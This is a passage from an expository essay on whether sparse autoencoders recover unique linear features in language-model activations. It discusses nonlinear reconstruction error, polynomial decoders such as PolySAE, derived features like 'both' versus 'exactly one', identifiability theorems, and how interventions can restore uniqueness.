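The three features at 120° illustrate this. Suppose an SAE has the correct atoms for the first two features but lacks the third. Suppose also that four kinds of input are equally common: one with no active feature, and one for each feature with the value 1. The SAE reconstructs the first two features exactly and returns zero for the third, so its error is a₃ when the third feature is active and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction from the activation, with a constant, explains 8/9 of this error's variance. The remaining ninth would count as nonlinear,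 although h = Az holds exactly. This happens because no linear readout can recover the third feature's value exactly, so the method has the same limitation as a linear probe.

Engels and colleagues found a similar problem in artificial data. They generated sparse sums of 100,000 random atoms in 4,000 dimensions and removed some atoms to imitate an incomplete SAE. The linear prediction should have recovered the removed part, but it left a remainder, which was largest when they removed an intermediate number of atoms. The method did better when they used an SAE's own reconstructions as the artificial activations. Adding noise to the second reconstruction then raised the estimated nonlinear error (a correlation of 0.90), while adding noise to the activations barely did (0.14). This fits their suggestion that the nonlinear part consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes.

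Other experiments narrow down the source of the nonlinear error only a little. Replacing the encoder with an iterative search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Wrong atoms could still be the main cause, as in the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its atoms were slightly harder to interpret. The nonlinear part may therefore contain fewer missing features, but the difference is small.

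*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same split to SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma model, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. One would expect this if specialised SAEs learn more of the missing features, whatever the remaining error consists of.

Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can approximate a curve more and more closely by using more atoms, so curvature alone does not imply that some error will always remain. An error floor is therefore not a reliable sign of curved features, and an error that shrinks with every larger dictionary does not show that the features are linear.

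### Adding product terms to the decoder

A more specific alternative to h = Az is that features interact, as in the earlier example with the extra term z₁z₂c. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds such terms for pairs and triples of features to an SAE's decoder. If interactions contributed much to the activations, this decoder should have a lower reconstruction error than a linear one.

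Adding product terms to the linear decoder did not generally reduce the error. The comparison covered four language models with three types of SAE each. To the reported precision, the extended decoder's error was lower in three of the twelve cases, the same in two and higher in seven. Since the extended decoder could match the linear one by setting the product terms to zero, the higher errors probably reflect difficulties in training. The product terms were also restricted to a small number of directions to keep the model manageable. The result therefore does not support strong interactions, but it is only weak evidence against them.

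The extended SAEs had more informative features. When Koromilas and colleagues predicted labels, such as the topic of a news article, from the single best feature, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) averaged about 8 points higher. This result concerns what the code entries mean, and a linear dictionary can reconstruct the same activations by giving a common combination its own atom, such as "Starbucks" for "star" and "coffee".

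### Testing predictions of the linear model

One can also test linearity by deriving consequences of the equation and checking them, rather than measuring how well the equation fits. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that h = Az with sparse codes and a well-behaved dictionary. They prove that an SAE with too few atoms should still recover true features, starting with the most common ones in its training data. The result requires a suitable sparsity level, a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, and data in which no two features always occur together.

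Many features of a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was usually 0% and never above 15%.

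If the features had changed completely with every increase in size, that would have counted against the linear model. But the prediction that "many features" would persist is loose, and the 30% that did not persist could be errors of training or a sign that the linear model is incomplete. Other structures could also produce persistent atoms. Under the theorem of Nelson and colleagues, for instance, two SAEs can agree on the flat patches that approximate a curved surface. Persistence is therefore better evidence that SAEs respond to a stable structure in the activations than that this structure is a sum of fixed directions. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAE measurements with those from random networks. Doing so here would show how much of the persistence depends on what the trained network has learned.

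## Linearity depends on what counts as a feature

Every test of h = Az uses a list of features, such as positions in a cartoon scene or the atoms of an SAE, and the same layer can pass with one list and fail with another. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce linear representations, and an example in their appendix shows how much the result depends on the list.

### Packing two numbers into one

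Let x and y be numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and let Z be a whole number. One can pack both into a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, Zx is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, so t = 3.52/10 = 0.352. The first decimal of t is the first decimal of x, and the remaining decimals are those of y. A later layer could therefore recover y exactly and x to within a tenth.

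The packed number is not linear in x. Raising x from 0.37 to 0.39 leaves t unchanged, and raising it to 0.40 makes t jump by 0.1. But suppose the features are z₁ = ⌊Zx⌋ and z₂ = y. Then

t = (1/Z)z₁ + (1/Z)z₂

and the map is exactly linear. Elhage and colleagues accept that one can see such cases as linear representations "with more exotic features". The uniqueness theorems still do not apply, because two atoms in one dimension always violate the spark condition.

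Packing x and y into t can save space. If x and y are spread evenly, the best reconstruction from t has a total squared error of 1/(12Z²), which is 1/108 for Z = 3, compared with 1/12 for storing only x or only the average of x and y. A network cannot compute the jumps exactly, but Elhage and colleagues found that packing still had the lower error when they replaced the jumps with steep slopes.

They still expect networks to use it rarely. Later layers mostly compute weighted sums, so they would have to unpack the numbers first, and matching packing and unpacking steps may be hard to learn. In this example, the two steps together need about 36 neurons before they beat linear storage. These reasons suggest, but do not prove, that networks tend to use simple features.

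### Every layer is linear in some list

The easiest way to make a layer linear is to count its own coordinates as features. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function from inputs to numbers, and each coordinate is such a function. The dictionary is then the identity matrix, and h = Az holds for any network.

Linearity is almost as easy to obtain if the features have to be built from properties chosen in advance. Suppose that the activation depends only on n yes-or-no properties x₁ to xₙ, each 0 or 1. Every coordinate of the activation is then a weighted sum of products of these properties. For two properties and any function f,

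f(x₁, x₂) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]x₁ + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]x₂ + [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]x₁x₂

For example, the function "exactly one is on", known as XOR, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) gives a short proof for any n. Each combination of values has a product with the factor xᵢ for every property that is on and 1 − xᵢ for every property that is off. This product is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, so f is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the value of f at its combination. Expanding the brackets gives a weighted sum of products of the properties. There are 2ⁿ such products, including the empty product, 1. They span the space of functions on the 2ⁿ combinations, which has 2ⁿ dimensions, so they are linearly independent and the weights are unique.

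Applying this to each coordinate of h shows that the layer is linear, up to a constant, in at most 2ⁿ − 1 features. For 20 properties, that is up to 1,048,575 features. The argument does not depend on any property of the network, so it also holds for a lookup table filled with random numbers.

The meaning of each product also depends on how one codes the properties. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, states the same theorem for properties with the values −1 and 1. The product x₁x₂ is then 1 when the two properties agree and −1 when they differ, so it represents XOR (with the sign reversed) instead of "both on".

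The small network described earlier, with two on-off inputs and the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), is linear in all four of these lists:

| Features | Atoms | Most features active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both on; exactly one on | (1, 0); (1, 1) | 1 |
| x₁; x₂; both on | (1, 1); (1, 1); (−1, −2) | 3 |
| Only x₁ on; only x₂ on; both on | (1, 1); (1, 1); (1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate of h; second coordinate of h | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 2 |

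The statement that the feature-to-activation map is linear therefore says nothing about a network until someone restricts the list of features.

### Which restrictions do the work

The uniqueness theorems rely on three requirements: that few features are active at once, that there are few in total, and that they vary independently. One could also require that people can understand the features or that later layers use them, but the theorems don't use either requirement.

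Both the number of features active on each input and the total number of features need to be small. If only the number of active features matters, a separate feature for every distinct activation is ideal, since each input then needs just one. If only the total matters, it is hard to find a smaller dictionary than the layer's own coordinates, but nearly all of them are active on every input. Together, the two requirements select the first list in the table, the only one with two features and one active at a time. The uniqueness theorem for one active feature applies to this list. Its features are "both on" and "exactly one on", whereas a person would probably have named the inputs x₁ and x₂.

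Peng and colleagues prove a more general result about this trade-off. Suppose that a dictionary with M atoms rebuilds every activation exactly from at most K of them, that any 2K atoms are far from linearly dependent, and that the codes are varied enough. Any other exact dictionary that is similarly well behaved must then use at least K atoms on some input. If it has fewer than M atoms, it must use at least 2K on some input. To prove the second claim, they link each original atom to the atoms that rebuild it in the other dictionary. If that dictionary always uses fewer than 2K atoms, each original atom can be matched to a different one of its atoms, so it must have at least M.

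The theorem requires feature values to vary continuously and every combination of K features to occur. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes a case where neither condition need hold. A model that represents three colours and three shapes could have six features, with two active for each object. An SAE with enough atoms could instead learn nine features, one for each coloured shape, with only one active for each object. The nine-feature dictionary is sparser but larger, so simplicity alone is not enough to choose between them.

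Requiring features to vary independently excludes most of the listed products. Including those products as features restores linearity but weakens uniqueness, as in the earlier example with z₁z₂. Peng and colleagues illustrate why independence matters with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical. If trees never appeared without sidewalks, the person would have no reason to separate them.

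Independence alone is not enough either, because it leaves normally distributed features ambiguous, as in ICA. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show how restrictions combine in general. Two explanations of the same activations differ by a transformation of the features, which must fit both the assumed kind of map and the assumed distribution of feature values. The features are identifiable if all such transformations are harmless, such as relabelling.

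Human understanding is a poor criterion for features because several incompatible lists of features can meet it. Lee and colleagues give an example from a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Both descriptions are easy to understand. If each variable is coded as −1 or 1, a piece's colour is the product of "mine or yours" and the colour of the player to move, so a layer that is linear in one description need not be linear in the other. These probes test the readout, but the choice of features matters in the same way for the feature-to-activation map.

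Elhage and colleagues reject understandability as a definition for a different reason. A network that predicts how proteins fold might discover a chemical structure that no person yet understands, and they would still want to call it a feature. Good scores on standard evaluations do not establish that an SAE has found features either, as the SAEs trained on random networks showed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with trained SAEs on four main measures. Shi and colleagues note that even SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions can score close to fully trained ones.

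Defining features by how later layers use them is closer to what people want from an explanation of a network. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes that true features should be a property of a model's weights, recognisable without the full dataset. The uniqueness theorems start from activations alone, so they would give the same dictionary for two networks that had the same activations at one layer but used them differently afterwards.

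Tests of whether a network uses a feature also need an assumption about how the network stores its features. In a causal abstraction test, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the activation, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching can use arbitrarily complicated functions, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear matching. Because the test then assumes linearity, passing it cannot independently establish which list of features makes the layer linear.

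### Whether a true list exists

Smith's essay distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are represented as atoms, and in the strong form, all or nearly all of them are. Many researchers also assume that each atom has a single meaning that a person can understand. Combined with the strong form, this assumption implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. Smith considers the weak form well supported but a complete catalogue implausible.

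One of Smith's objections is that the world may not divide into simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but one could split it into breeds, and nothing obvious determines whether a network should have separate features for "dog" and "greyhound". Another is that some useful quantities have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to any property of the input that a person would recognise.

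Smith also follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in arguing that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program represents the decision but may have no variable that represents the reason. A catalogue of features could then omit much of what the system knows, even if every entry were correct. This objection concerns whether a catalogue explains the whole model, so it does not contradict h = Az at a particular layer.

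Defenders of a true list of features can point to economy, recurrence and causal use. Peng and colleagues prove that economy can determine the list, but only if a sufficiently varied sparse dictionary exists, which sceptics doubt. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might take the strength of their conclusion as evidence against linear representation.

The argument from recurrence is empirical. Peng and colleagues also looked for broad and narrow features in the same SAE. They used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and at every level the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 atoms recovered the labels best. One large SAE had features for "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane", each a special case of the one before. This suggests that a network may represent both dogs and greyhounds, which would answer the earlier question. It also means that features do not vary independently,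 since jazz is always music.

These SAEs differed in size and training data, but each comparison was within one model. Elhage and colleagues propose a criterion that spans models, where a feature is a property that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in any sufficiently large network. They admit this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to features seen only in superposition, because even very large networks may never have dedicated neurons for most of their features.

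Causal evidence comes from interventions, such as increasing the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which steers the model towards writing about the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction affects the model's output, but weaker evidence for a particular dictionary, because another dictionary could describe the same change to the activation as a combination of several atoms. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which makes causal relevance part of its definition of a feature, likewise warns that a structure found this way may be only one of many that represent the same concept.

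Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, the component inside the network, from the content, what that component represents. A uniqueness theorem can at most determine the vehicles, which here are the atoms and their codes. It doesn't establish whether each has a content that people can name. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith found a version that makes claims only about the vehicles more defensible, but remained sceptical of it.

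Even that version needs a definition of "feature" fixed in advance, because, as Smith notes, a vaguer definition could make the hypothesis compatible with most counterexamples. Smith would count a structure as evidence against the hypothesis if it served a clear purpose in the network but could not be described by single directions. Several language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Like the angle in the earlier example, the circle is linear in a sine and a cosine but not in a single number. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* adds that circles can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features, so the shape alone does not refute linearity.

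To prevent this, Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity specify the model, layer, feature and dataset before anyone tests it. Their definition concerns a linear readout of one feature at a time, so it does not cover h = Az, which is a claim about all the features together.

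## What is lost when one feature is a function of others

A network's nonlinear layers compute new features from earlier ones, and the earlier ones often remain available. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose that the stream already holds two on-off features, a for "the text is a question" and b for "the text is in French", with atoms p and q. The next layer can compute c = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only for French questions, and add it along a new direction s. The activation is then

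h = ap + bq + cs

The layer now represents all three features, although a and b determine c. This makes c a derived feature, meaning its value is a function of other features in the same layer.

The uniqueness theorems require a linear map from features to activations and codes that vary freely, but neither way of describing this layer meets both requirements. If c is listed as a feature, the map is linear, but the features depend on each other. If c is left out, a and b can vary freely, but the map is nonlinear because the activation for a French question is not the sum of p and q.

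### Three dictionaries for the same activations

We write each state of the two features as (a, b). The activation is zero for (0, 0), p for (1, 0), q for (0, 1), and r = p + q + s for (1, 1). We assume that p, q and r are linearly independent. All three dictionaries in the table then rebuild every activation exactly.

| Dictionary | Features | Atoms | Active features for (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
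|---|---|---|---|
| State | only a; only b; both | p; q; r | 1, 1, 1 |
| AND | a; b; both | p; q; r − p − q | 1, 1, 3 |
| XOR | a; b; exactly one | (p + r − q)/2; (q + r − p)/2; (p + q − r)/2 | 2, 2, 2 |

In the XOR dictionary, for example, a French question activates the atoms for a and b, which add up to r. An English question activates the atoms for a and "exactly one", which add up to p.

The AND dictionary matches how this network built the layer. But a network that computed "exactly one" and added it along a suitable direction could produce the same four activations, so we cannot tell from the activations alone which feature a network computed.

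The state dictionary is the sparsest, but it has no feature for "question" or "French". An English question activates one atom and a French question activates another, so a researcher looking for a general "question" feature would not find one. The state dictionary also minimizes the usual SAE penalty, the sum of the absolute code values. If atoms have length one, this sum is at least the length of the activation, by the triangle inequality, and the state dictionary reaches this lower limit on every input.

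The uniqueness theorem for one active feature applies to this layer, but the unique dictionary is the state dictionary, not the one the network used.

The data determine which of the other two dictionaries is sparser. Let m be the share of French questions among inputs with at least one of the features. The AND dictionary uses 1 + 2m atoms on average and the XOR dictionary always uses 2, so the AND dictionary is sparser only when m is below one half.

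### The freedom to redefine a feature

AND and XOR belong to an infinite family of dictionaries. Replace c with

c′ = γc + δa + εb

where γ is not zero. Solving for c and substituting the result into h = ap + bq + cs gives

h = a(p − (δ/γ)s) + b(q − (ε/γ)s) + c′(s/γ)

The map is still linear and the reconstruction is still exact. Since "exactly one" equals a + b − 2c, the XOR dictionary has γ = −2 and δ = ε = 1. Changing γ to −1 turns the third feature into "at least one".

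The third feature's atom changes only in length or sign, so comparing atoms may not reveal the difference. If p = (1, 0, 0), q = (0, 1, 0) and s = (0, 0, 1), the XOR atoms are (1, 0, ½), (0, 1, ½) and (0, 0, −½). Their absolute cosine similarity to the AND atoms averages 0.93. For the third atom it is exactly 1, even though that atom represents "both" in one dictionary and "exactly one" in the other.

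One can also redefine a and b and leave c alone. With a′ = a − δc and b′ = b − εc,

h = a′p + b′q + c(s + δp + εq)

This time only the atom for c changes. Setting δ = ε = 1 gives the state dictionary, because a − c is 1 only for questions not in French.

### Why sparsity and independence normally prevent this

If c were not a derived feature, redefining it as c + δa would make the codes less sparse. Suppose that a, b and c occur alone and in every combination, with continuously varying values. The new feature is then active whenever a occurs without c, so those inputs need an extra active feature. When a and c occur together, the new feature is zero only if their values cancel exactly, which has probability zero.

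With a derived feature, cancellation can be systematic. The combination a + b − 2c is zero for every French question, so switching from AND to XOR removes one active feature from each of them. The switch also adds one to every input with only a or only b, so the comparison depends on m. Redefining a as a − c removes a from the code of every French question and never adds an active feature, because c never occurs without a. Feature absorption in SAEs, where a specific feature replaces a general one on the inputs they share, follows this pattern.

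Requiring independent features normally rules out the same changes. If a, b and c are independent, the covariance of c′ with a is δ times the variance of a, so c′ can be independent of a only if δ is zero. The same holds for b and ε. But when c means "both a and b", it is correlated with a and b, so the requirement would rule out the AND dictionary too.

One might require only that the third feature be uncorrelated with the other two. Suppose that a and b are independent and occur with probabilities π₁ and π₂. The only combination that is uncorrelated with both, apart from its scale, is

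c − π₂a − π₁b

If both probabilities are one half, this is "exactly one" multiplied by −½. If both are 1%, it is almost the same as "both". So the rule would give the third feature different meanings on two collections of text, even though the network is the same.

In Squires and Ravikumar's framework, a feature that is a function of others violates the restrictions on feature values, not the restriction on the map. In independent component analysis with as many features as dimensions, requiring only a linear map allows every invertible linear mixture of the features. Requiring the features to be independent with equal variance leaves only rotations and reflections, and excluding normal distributions leaves only harmless relabelling, including changes of sign. Their version of the dictionary-learning theorem instead requires feature distributions that spread over the whole set of k-sparse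 codes. A derived feature confines the codes to a small part of that set, so the theorem no longer rules out the other mixtures.

### Derived features that leave no trace

The function in this example is nonlinear. If it were linear, the derived feature would disappear from the dictionary altogether. Let c = a + b, the number of the two properties that a text has. Then

h = ap + bq + (a + b)s = a(p + s) + b(q + s)

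The activations now fit a dictionary with only two atoms, p + s and q + s. They don't show whether the network computed c separately and added it along s. A linear probe can still recover c by adding the readouts for a and b, so a successful probe doesn't show that c has its own atom. The same happens when c = 1 − a, as with "not a question", except that the dictionary also needs a constant term.

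When the function is nonlinear, the activations no longer fit in the plane of two atoms. In the example they span three dimensions, so the layer must contain something besides one fixed direction each for a and b. But we cannot tell from the extra dimension whether that something is "both", "exactly one" or another combination.

### Which premises fail

All three dictionaries reconstruct the activations without error, and their atoms are linearly independent, so they also satisfy the spark condition. The problem is which features are active together. In the AND dictionary, c never occurs alone, and a and b never occur together without c. Only three of the seven nonempty sets of features appear.

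The XOR dictionary fails the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem for another reason. With k = 2, all three possible pairs of features occur: English questions activate a and "exactly one", French statements activate b and "exactly one", and French questions activate a and b. But because each feature is either on or off, each pair occurs with only one combination of activation values, and the theorem requires more.

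The richness condition of Nelson and colleagues requires less variety, but the AND dictionary fails it too, because any two codes that contain c also share a and b. The condition also requires disjoint codes, and the XOR dictionary fails it because any two of its codes overlap. Only the state dictionary meets the condition. A trained SAE could therefore pass a check of this condition because it had learned states instead of the features a and b.

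Nelson and colleagues' experiments on artificial data do not test this situation. They drew the code values as independent random numbers and kept the largest, so no feature was a function of two others. Their best SAE was almost perfectly stable on these data, but this does not show how it would behave with derived features.

Continuous feature values solve part of the problem. Suppose a and b vary in strength and c = ab, so that h = ap + bq + (ab)s. One atom per state is no longer enough, because activations with both a and b on point in different directions. For example, a = 1 and b = 2 gives p + 2q + 2s, which is not a multiple of p + q + s, the activation when a = b = 1. Activations with only a or only b on still lie along p or q respectively, so a dictionary that uses a single atom for each case must contain both directions.

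The atom for c remains undetermined even then, because we can replace a with a − δc and b with b − εc and change the atom for c to s + δp + εq. For almost all values, the same three features are still active when both a and b are on, so the codes are equally sparse. SAEs usually allow only nonnegative code values, which limits the size of δ and ε but does not force them to be zero. More data of the same kind would not help, because c would still never occur without a and b.

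### Disagreement about interventions

The choice between these dictionaries matters mainly because researchers use them to intervene on the network as well as to reconstruct activations. They remove or amplify one feature and observe how the network's output changes. Suppose a researcher takes the activation r for a French question and removes the third atom's contribution.

| Dictionary | Third feature | Activation after removal |
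|---|---|---|
| AND | both | p + q |
| State | both | 0 |
| XOR | exactly one | r |

With the state dictionary, the result is the activation for a text that is neither a question nor in French. With the XOR dictionary, nothing changes, because the third feature was not active. With the AND dictionary, the result is p + q, which no input produces. Later layers never received such an activation in training, so their response might be weak evidence of how they use c on ordinary text.

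The first two rows show that a feature's name does not fully define an intervention. The third feature is "both" in each dictionary and has the value 1 for the same inputs. Removing it leaves "question" and "French" in place with one dictionary but deletes everything with the other.

The disagreement disappears if the researcher specifies the new state and changes all the features accordingly. To turn the French question into a French statement, for example, the activation must change from r to q. With the AND dictionary, the researcher switches off both a and c, since r − p − (r − p − q) = q. With the XOR dictionary, the researcher switches off a and switches on "exactly one", and with the state dictionary, replaces "both" with "only b". These edits all give q, but choosing them requires knowing how the features depend on each other. Switching off a alone does not give q with any of the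 dictionaries. It gives r − p with the AND dictionary, (q + r − p)/2 with the XOR dictionary, and r with the state dictionary, where "only a" was not active.

### What the dictionaries share

The three dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space, so the group of features occupies the same part of the activation in each. They also support the same linear readouts. Because p, q and r are linearly independent, a probe vector can be chosen to give any three numbers as its dot products with them. Probes for "question", "French", "both" and "exactly one" would therefore all succeed, whichever dictionary the network used.

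A method may still be able to separate the group from the rest of the layer. Suppose that a fourth feature, such as "mentions a country", varies in strength and occurs both with and without the three in the group. Mixing it into the group makes the codes less sparse, for the same reason that mixing ordinary features does. If the features outside the group meet the usual premises, two equally sparse dictionaries might then have the same three-dimensional space for the group but divide it differently.

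Hillar and Sommer's proof identifies individual atoms from the intersections of subspaces, which suggests why recovery could stop at the level of subspaces. If a group of features always appears together, no intersection isolates any one of them, although the group's subspace can still match. In the experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, different SAEs also agreed only on the shared plane, but because of crowding rather than dependence.

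Reporting such a group as a unit would be more reliable than interpreting each of its atoms separately, but less informative, since the group in the example includes everything from "question" to "exactly one".

### Dropping the derived feature

Taking c off the list leaves only a and b, and the decoder must produce the third direction from their product:

h = ap + bq + abs

PolySAE, the extended sparse autoencoder of Koromilas and colleagues, combines an ordinary SAE encoder with a decoder of this kind:

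ĥ = β + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here β is a constant vector, and z ⊗ z lists all products of two code entries. The columns of B are the directions assigned to these products, and the columns of Γ are the directions assigned to products of three entries. Training adjusts the weights λ₂ and λ₃.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so giving each pair its own direction would be impractical. Koromilas and colleagues compute a small number of weighted sums of the code entries, typically 64, and then square and cube them. Squaring a sum produces products of different entries, as in (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². All interactions therefore share a few directions, and for GPT-2 Small the extra terms add only about 3% more parameters.

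In such a decoder, a feature's effect depends on other features. In the example, switching on a adds ap to an English text and a(p + bs) to a French one. A list of atoms therefore doesn't fully describe the features, because it omits how they interact.

PolySAE's features predicted labels better than those of ordinary SAEs and also separated classes of text more clearly. Koromilas and colleagues found that the distributions of feature values for texts with and without a label were roughly 2 to 10 times as far apart in PolySAE as in ordinary SAEs. In 9 of 12 comparisons, using five features instead of one improved a classifier less with PolySAE than with an ordinary SAE, which suggests that a single PolySAE feature already contained more of the relevant information.

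To test whether the product terms merely track which features occur together, they compared the strength of each feature pair's interaction with how often the pair was active on the same token. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance between features had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts. The low correlation rules out co-occurrence as a simple explanation for the interactions, but it is weak evidence that they represent meaningful combinations, since random interaction weights would also be almost uncorrelated with the counts.

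More direct evidence comes from a language model that scored 70,000 pairs of features, from 0 to 1, on how well their interaction matched the combined concept the two features suggest. Examples include "genetic" with "mod", for genetically modified organisms, and "star" with "coffee", for Starbucks. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. The strength of this evidence depends on how many randomly chosen pairs would score as high.

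Koromilas and colleagues argue that a linear decoder with only "star" and "coffee" features cannot distinguish Starbucks from a text where the two merely occur together. A decoder that also uses products of features has the same limitation. If two activations have the same value for every feature, their products are the same too, and so are their reconstructions. The products allow a combination to have its own direction, but the decoder can distinguish the two cases only if their feature values differ.

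They also tested whether the features can steer GPT-2 Small. For 27 combined concepts, they added the linear atoms of the two component features to the activations and checked how highly the model ranked the intended next word. Adding the atoms for "Canada" and "oil", for instance, led the model to write about the Keystone XL pipeline. Over 324 combinations of concept and prompt, PolySAE's atoms improved the rank in 71% of cases compared with no steering and worsened it in three. PolySAE's atoms also did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. However, the concepts came from interactions that PolySAE had learned, which may have favoured it. The steering vectors also contained no product term, so the test shows that training with products produced useful atoms, but it doesn't show that the model itself multiplies features.

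### Uniqueness for polynomial decoders

Dropping c does not by itself make the remaining features unique. In the on-off example, let x be "exactly one". The pair a and x determines the state as well as a and b do, and

h = ar + xq + ax(p − q − r)

An English question has a = x = 1, which gives r + q + p − q − r = p. A French statement has a = 0 and x = 1, which gives q, and a French question has a = 1 and x = 0, which gives r. A decoder with products can therefore use "question" and "exactly one" without a "French" feature. With either pair of features, two are active in one of these three states and one is active in each of the other two. Using a and b is sparser only if French questions are rarer than English questions.

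This particular swap is impossible when the features take continuous values. Suppose that a and b vary over a region of the plane, and that a learned decoder reconstructs the activations as a polynomial of degree two in two learned features, which also fill a region. Because p, q and s are linearly independent, linear readouts of h give a, b and ab, so all three are polynomials of degree at most two in the learned features. The degree of a product of polynomials is the sum of their degrees. Since neither a nor b is constant, both have degree one. The learned features are therefore linear functions of a and b, up to constants.

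Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for polynomials of any fixed degree. They study how to recover latent variables from inputs, but the same mathematics applies to recovering features from activations. The learned features equal the true ones up to an invertible linear transformation and a shift, even if the true ones are statistically dependent. The theorem requires that feature values fill an open region, which excludes any feature that is an exact function of others, so c has to be removed from the list.

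The remaining linear mixture is the same ambiguity that sparsity has to resolve for a linear decoder. Ahuja and colleagues offer another way to remove it. Two features have independent support if every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other, even if the two are correlated. If every pair of features has independent support, and each feature has a bounded range and takes values close to both ends of it, then requiring independent support of the learned features determines them up to order, scale and shift. In the example, a and b could meet this requirement if they varied continuously, but a and c could not, because c is always zero when a is.

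In simulations with six or ten latent variables, this method recovered the variables well when they were uniformly distributed, with average correlations between 91% and 99%. When they came from a causal model whose variables restricted each other's values, the correlations were only 59% to 73%. The theorem would lead one to expect this, since these variables did not have independent support.

The theorem is far from covering SAEs. It requires at least as many dimensions as the polynomial has terms, including squares and the constant. A degree-two polynomial in d features has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 terms, so the theorem covers at most 37 features in a layer with 768 dimensions. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since one of the simulations used 286 terms in 200 dimensions and still recovered uniform latent variables almost perfectly up to a linear transformation. Ahuja and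 colleagues also prove a version for polynomials with few terms that needs fewer dimensions. The requirement that feature values fill an open region is harder to avoid. If only 64 of 16,384 features are active at a time, the codes lie on 64-dimensional slices, which together contain no open region.

Koromilas and colleagues keep the weights of PolySAE's different weighted sums perpendicular to remove rotations among the interaction directions. This makes the description of the interactions less arbitrary, but it does not determine which features interact. For example, it would not rule out replacing "French" with "exactly one".

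### Interventions that restore uniqueness

All these cases lack information about what would happen if c changed while a and b stayed the same. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent variables that influence each other, gets this information from experiments.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two latent variables, where Z₁ equals −Z₂ plus random noise and the map to the observed data is linear. The atoms are (−2, 2) for Z₁ and (2, −1) for Z₂. A second explanation replaces Z₁ with Z₁ + Z₂, which is just the noise and therefore independent of Z₂, and changes the atom for Z₂ to (4, −3). Both explanations give the same observed data, even when an experiment changes the variance of Z₂, so this experiment cannot distinguish them. This is the substitution c′ = γc + δa + εb with a single influencing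 variable.

Squires and colleagues show that, without experiments, data from such models can always be explained by independent latent variables. The latent variables and the map are unique up to order and scale if there is ordinary data plus one experiment for each latent variable that cuts the influence of all other variables on it. In the worst case, omitting even one of these experiments leaves several explanations possible.

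Their model assumes that the latent variables influence each other linearly, which excludes a feature such as "both". *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction but keeps the linear map to the data. It distinguishes hard interventions, which cut all influences on a variable, from soft ones, which only change how the variable depends on its influences. One hard intervention per latent variable is enough to recover the variables up to order and scale. One soft intervention per latent variable recovers each variable only up to a linear mixture with the variables that directly or indirectly influence it. For c, this mixture is again γc + δa + εb.

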